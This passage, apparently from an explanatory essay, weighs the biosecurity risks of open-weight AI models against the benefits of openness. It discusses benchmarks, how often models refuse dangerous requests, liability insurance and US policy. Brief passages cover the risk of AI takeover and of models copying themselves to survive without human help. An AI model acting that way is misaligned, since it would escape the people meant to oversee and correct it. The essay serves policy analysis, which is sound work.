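The best recent comparison of open and closed models in biology is *BioStudyBench* (October 2026), which uses 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published after the models were trained. Given the data and the tools to analyse it, closed models reached the published result 89 per cent of the time on average, and open models 70 per cent. When the models had only their existing knowledge, the averages fell to 40 and 26 per cent. The best open model, GLM 5.3, scored 81 per cent with data, ahead of one of the four closed models. The tasks test the analysis of ordinary research, not the ability to make a virus, and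 the scores cannot be converted into a lag in months between open and closed models.

The leading closed models may also be improving more slowly in this field. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". If that continues, open models will have a smaller gap to close.

Open models have been catching up with closed ones in ability, but the best closed models have pulled ahead in refusing dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often 52 models refused questions about dangerous biology. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them, while the best open one refused fewer than half, even before anyone had tampered with it. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions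 more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. SecureBio had not yet tested how well the refusals hold up when people try to get around them. Still, the critics' argument that a closed model would answer anyway is weaker than it was in 2023. As closed models become better protected, releasing an open model of the same ability adds more risk.

The novices in the trials used the closed models of mid-2025. Given a lag of four to eight months, anyone can now download a model at least as good, if CAISI's comparison holds for biology. Hong and colleagues also arranged for the models to run without the filters that normally screen for dangerous topics, so their trial is the closest available measurement of how much today's open models would help a beginner in a laboratory. The results point to a modest benefit or none. Nobody has run the same trial with the closed models of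 late 2026, which on these estimates will have open equivalents by the summer of 2027.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander finds the delay, which he puts at about six months, reassuring. On the risk of AI turning against people, he thinks that if closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, they will have those six months to warn of dangerous open models and prepare for them. On bioterrorism, he expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments would react to the first small attack long before anyone could carry out a huge one. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the small attack might never come.

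This concession matters a great deal for the attacks that Esvelt fears. An anthrax letter kills only the people it reaches, so more effective letters might at first kill a few more people, which would serve as a warning. A virus that spreads from person to person either dies out or starts a pandemic, so the first successful attempt could be the catastrophe. Even if a smaller attack came first, a government could ban only further releases, and people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

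## What he asks of lawmakers and developers, and the case for openness

Esvelt's fourth premise is that, beyond some level of capability, the harm from misuse outweighs the benefits of openness. Without this premise, someone could accept that open models will make pandemics easier to cause and still want developers to publish them for those benefits. He and his co-authors thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of that level, and their proposed policy did not require lawmakers to decide in advance which models were too dangerous to publish.

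### Insurance against a catastrophe

They took the idea from nuclear power. The owner of a nuclear plant must pay for any damage the plant causes, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Gopal and colleagues proposed a milder rule for the developers of the most capable AI models:

1. Lawmakers define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, the economic damage or both, perhaps using Covid-19 as a yardstick.
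2. A developer that publishes a model's weights becomes liable for any foreseeable catastrophe to which the model contributes, even if a stranger removed the safeguards and a terrorist used the result. A developer that loses its weights through theft or accident is liable too.
3. Developers must insure themselves against this liability, and those that don't face severe criminal penalties.
4. Insurers charge according to the risk, which at first depends mainly on how much the model can do in biology. Cover costs nothing for a model that offers no feasible way to cause a catastrophe. Premiums rise as other ways of causing one become foreseeable.

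The law would not need to specify any safety tests. Insurers charge more when they are uncertain, so developers would have a reason to hire the best outside evaluators. Gopal and colleagues thought this would also protect the AI industry from its own accidents, since comparatively minor accidents had set back nuclear power, perhaps permanently.

The European Union's draft AI Act seemed to make whoever released a model liable for foreseeable harm, though some governments wanted to exempt fully open-source models. Gopal and colleagues thought the Act would fall short even without that exemption, because if a terrorist used an altered model, liability would probably fall on whoever had altered and posted it. That person might be anonymous and could hardly pay for the damage from a pandemic, while the company that built the model would owe nothing.

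The proposal does not ban release, but its insurance requirement could have that effect. Covid-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, more than any insurer could pay, and a developer that could not get cover could not legally publish. Gopal and colleagues allowed for a cap on liability, like the one American law gives nuclear operators. Insurers might then offer cover, but taxpayers would again bear the worst losses, which the scheme was meant to prevent.

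The scheme has other gaps. A court might never establish which model had helped the person who started a pandemic, particularly if that person ran the model at home. An American law would be hard to enforce against the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models. The scheme also covers only weights that a developer publishes or loses, so the maker of a closed chatbot that gave a terrorist the same help would owe nothing.

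### What Esvelt has asked for since

When Esvelt presented his views to a committee of the California Assembly on 27 May 2025, he listed liability as one of several options. His summary slide also included protection for whistleblowers and mandatory safety tests, whose results companies would publish with the dangerous parts removed. He noted that such rules could be limited to large companies.

He discussed withholding a model only in spare slides after the closing one, so the legislators may not have seen them. He called it the "highest-cost option" because he expected developers to refuse without strong evidence that a model could cause catastrophic harm, and convincing them would almost certainly mean telling them how to cause it. But he also warned in these slides of vulnerabilities "without any foreseeable solutions", so he had no good substitute for withholding the weights, despite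 its drawbacks. He did not ask, in these slides or in the 2023 paper, for a law against publishing weights.

His requests in 2026 have focused more on access to dangerous biology than on weights. In April he urged AI companies, through The New York Times, to reserve sensitive biology for approved users, which they cannot do once people have downloaded a model. A developer that followed his advice could publish a model's weights only if it had kept the restricted material out of the training data, a protection that has so far taken few resources to undo.

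In August Esvelt told GBH that the US government should consider extending a new funding ban to computational methods of designing pandemic viruses. The ban covered work to make viruses that could infect humans and escape their immunity, but it exempted computational research. Extending it would stop scientists from using federal money to train models to design pandemic viruses. Private companies could still train such models, and Esvelt found it hard to see how anyone could prevent this work everywhere.

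### What openness offers

Much of the technology industry made the opposite case in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it. They include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and led a statement in favour of openness in 2023.

The signatories argue first that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition among many developers lowers prices and stops a few companies from keeping most of the gains.

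The signatories also think openness makes AI safer. Thieves can break into closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. When the weights are public, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards. The letter compares this to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

Recent events support the worry about depending on one supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its Claude models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and abruptly disabled both models for all customers. Nobody could have disabled a model that people had already downloaded. Esvelt wants developers to keep this power to withdraw a model, but their customers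 have good reason to fear it.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute, so they turned to related fields. They cite a forecast that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. They also report that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

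These figures suggest that openness is valuable, but they provide little evidence about the models that worry Esvelt. He objects to publishing the most capable models, which companies seldom need for tasks such as sorting invoices or summarising documents. His fourth premise depends on how much people gain from an open frontier model that they could not get from a weaker open model or a closed one, and neither the letter nor *Beyond the Binary* answers that question.

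### Defenders with the same tools

The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which is much of what Esvelt argues. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Their example is from cybersecurity, where a company can use a model to find weaknesses in its own software before a criminal does. They mention neither Esvelt nor pandemics. Critics who have answered his work directly, such as those who discussed the hackathon in 2023, mostly disputed how much the models helped.

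In 2023, one critic applied the defenders' argument to biology, in reply to a biosecurity researcher who shared Esvelt's concerns. The critic argued that if terrorists had a powerful open model, so would the police and the companies that make DNA. Such a company might even need a model without safeguards to recognise what a terrorist would order. The critic expected defenders to win in the long run but thought that new attacks could appear faster than defences, and so recommended that developers give defenders a new model first and publish it later.

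The researcher liked the idea of a delay but thought it would have to be long. Software companies often get about 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but biology first needed universal screening of DNA orders, better disease surveillance and much better protective equipment. The researcher agreed that an open model would add little danger once all of these were in place. Better screening was still needed in 2025, when Esvelt's California slides described a test in which nearly all the DNA suppliers had filled an order they should have questioned.

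Esvelt doubts the argument mainly because biological defences are slow. Gopal and colleagues observed that Covid-19 spread around the world in weeks, while countermeasures took over a year to develop and distribute. A software company can send out a fix in hours. Esvelt went further in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (October 2026), arguing that vaccines and treatments that work against natural evolution "will fail miserably against a competent attacker" who can design around them.

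The word "competent" matters here because the essay's main historical example is the Soviet weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of researchers, and a small group with a chatbot falls far short of that. Esvelt also thinks some defences can work. He has recommended protective equipment since 2022, and a good mask works even against a new virus.

Defenders can also get capable models without a public release of the weights. A company can give vetted biologists a version of a closed model that refuses less, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study. But then a few companies decide who counts as a defender, and a small laboratory in a poor country may not get access. The signatories want open weights partly to avoid depending on those companies.

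### An estimate of the deaths

In 2025 an AI safety researcher tried to quantify the trade-off by comparing the publication of a model's weights with keeping the model closed behind good safeguards. The estimate covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons.

The researcher assumed that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people. If publication raised the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, it would cause an expected 30,000 additional deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million).

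The researcher's own estimate was higher, at about 100,000 expected deaths, because the researcher thought that the increase was somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, that some pandemics would be far deadlier than Covid-19, and that one attack might inspire others. There is no full calculation, but the total would be the same if the chance of a Covid-sized pandemic rose by about 0.33 points, or if the chance of one that killed 100 million people rose by 0.1 points.

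The researcher valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubted that publishing the weights would add that much more to the economy than offering the same models in closed form. If these were the only considerations, Esvelt's fourth premise would hold for such models.

The researcher nevertheless concluded that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the danger of AI systems taking control from humanity. The researcher put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average across all outcomes, or 1.6 billion out of 8 billion. On those figures, open models would offset 100,000 deaths if they reduced the danger by one part in 16,000. The researcher thought they probably would, since outside scientists can study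 open models freely and the public sees sooner what AI can do.

Because the death toll seemed large and the benefit uncertain, the researcher would not campaign for release, but also advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against it. This advice applied only to less capable models, because the researcher expected release to become harmful overall once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help, and probably also once they could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

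Someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely could use the same numbers, which are guesses, to support Esvelt. One reader thought 0.1 points was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists have ignored many easier ways to cause great damage. A third noted that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that remains true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which would make the case for releasing the most dangerous ones much weaker.

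### Conditions for release

Several proposals would allow some releases and prevent others. Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system in which developers publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. More dangerous models would stay closed or go to a restricted group. They think a single rule for all open-weight models makes no sense, because some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others.

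A tiered system is close to what Esvelt and his co-authors wanted from insurance, because in both schemes the freedom to publish depends on what a model can do. Under the insurance scheme, an insurer sets the price and loses money if it is wrong. A tiered system needs somebody to set the standards, and in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted industry standards. One company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had recently released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety rules.

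Anthropic did not sign the July 2026 letter. It said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*. This is close to Esvelt's position, although the statement does not specify who decides what is dangerous. In the same essay, Scott Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, and that he knows of none that makes opposing open weights central to its work.

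A worst-case test before release, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would give insurers or regulators a result to judge. But OpenAI judged its result partly by comparing it with models that were already available. If every developer does that, they can use each release to justify a slightly more capable one, and the industry could pass Esvelt's threshold in small steps without any single model looking much more dangerous than the last. A fixed limit on what an open model may do in biology would prevent this, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

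### The exemption in Washington

The US government has so far favoured openness, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the risks of advanced AI. The order directed agencies to create a classified process for testing models and a voluntary arrangement for seeing the most advanced ones before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

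Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that, according to three people familiar with the arrangement, it would not apply to open-weight models. It would focus on the cybersecurity risks of the leading American models. But on the same day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open models. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

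The exemption for open models is the reverse of what Esvelt's argument would suggest. Officials would examine the models that a company can still repair or withdraw after release, but not open models, which it can't. Open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, which weakens the best defence of the exemption, that they are less capable.

The US government's enthusiasm for open weights has limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. Those measures might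 change which open models Americans use, but anyone can still download the Chinese ones.
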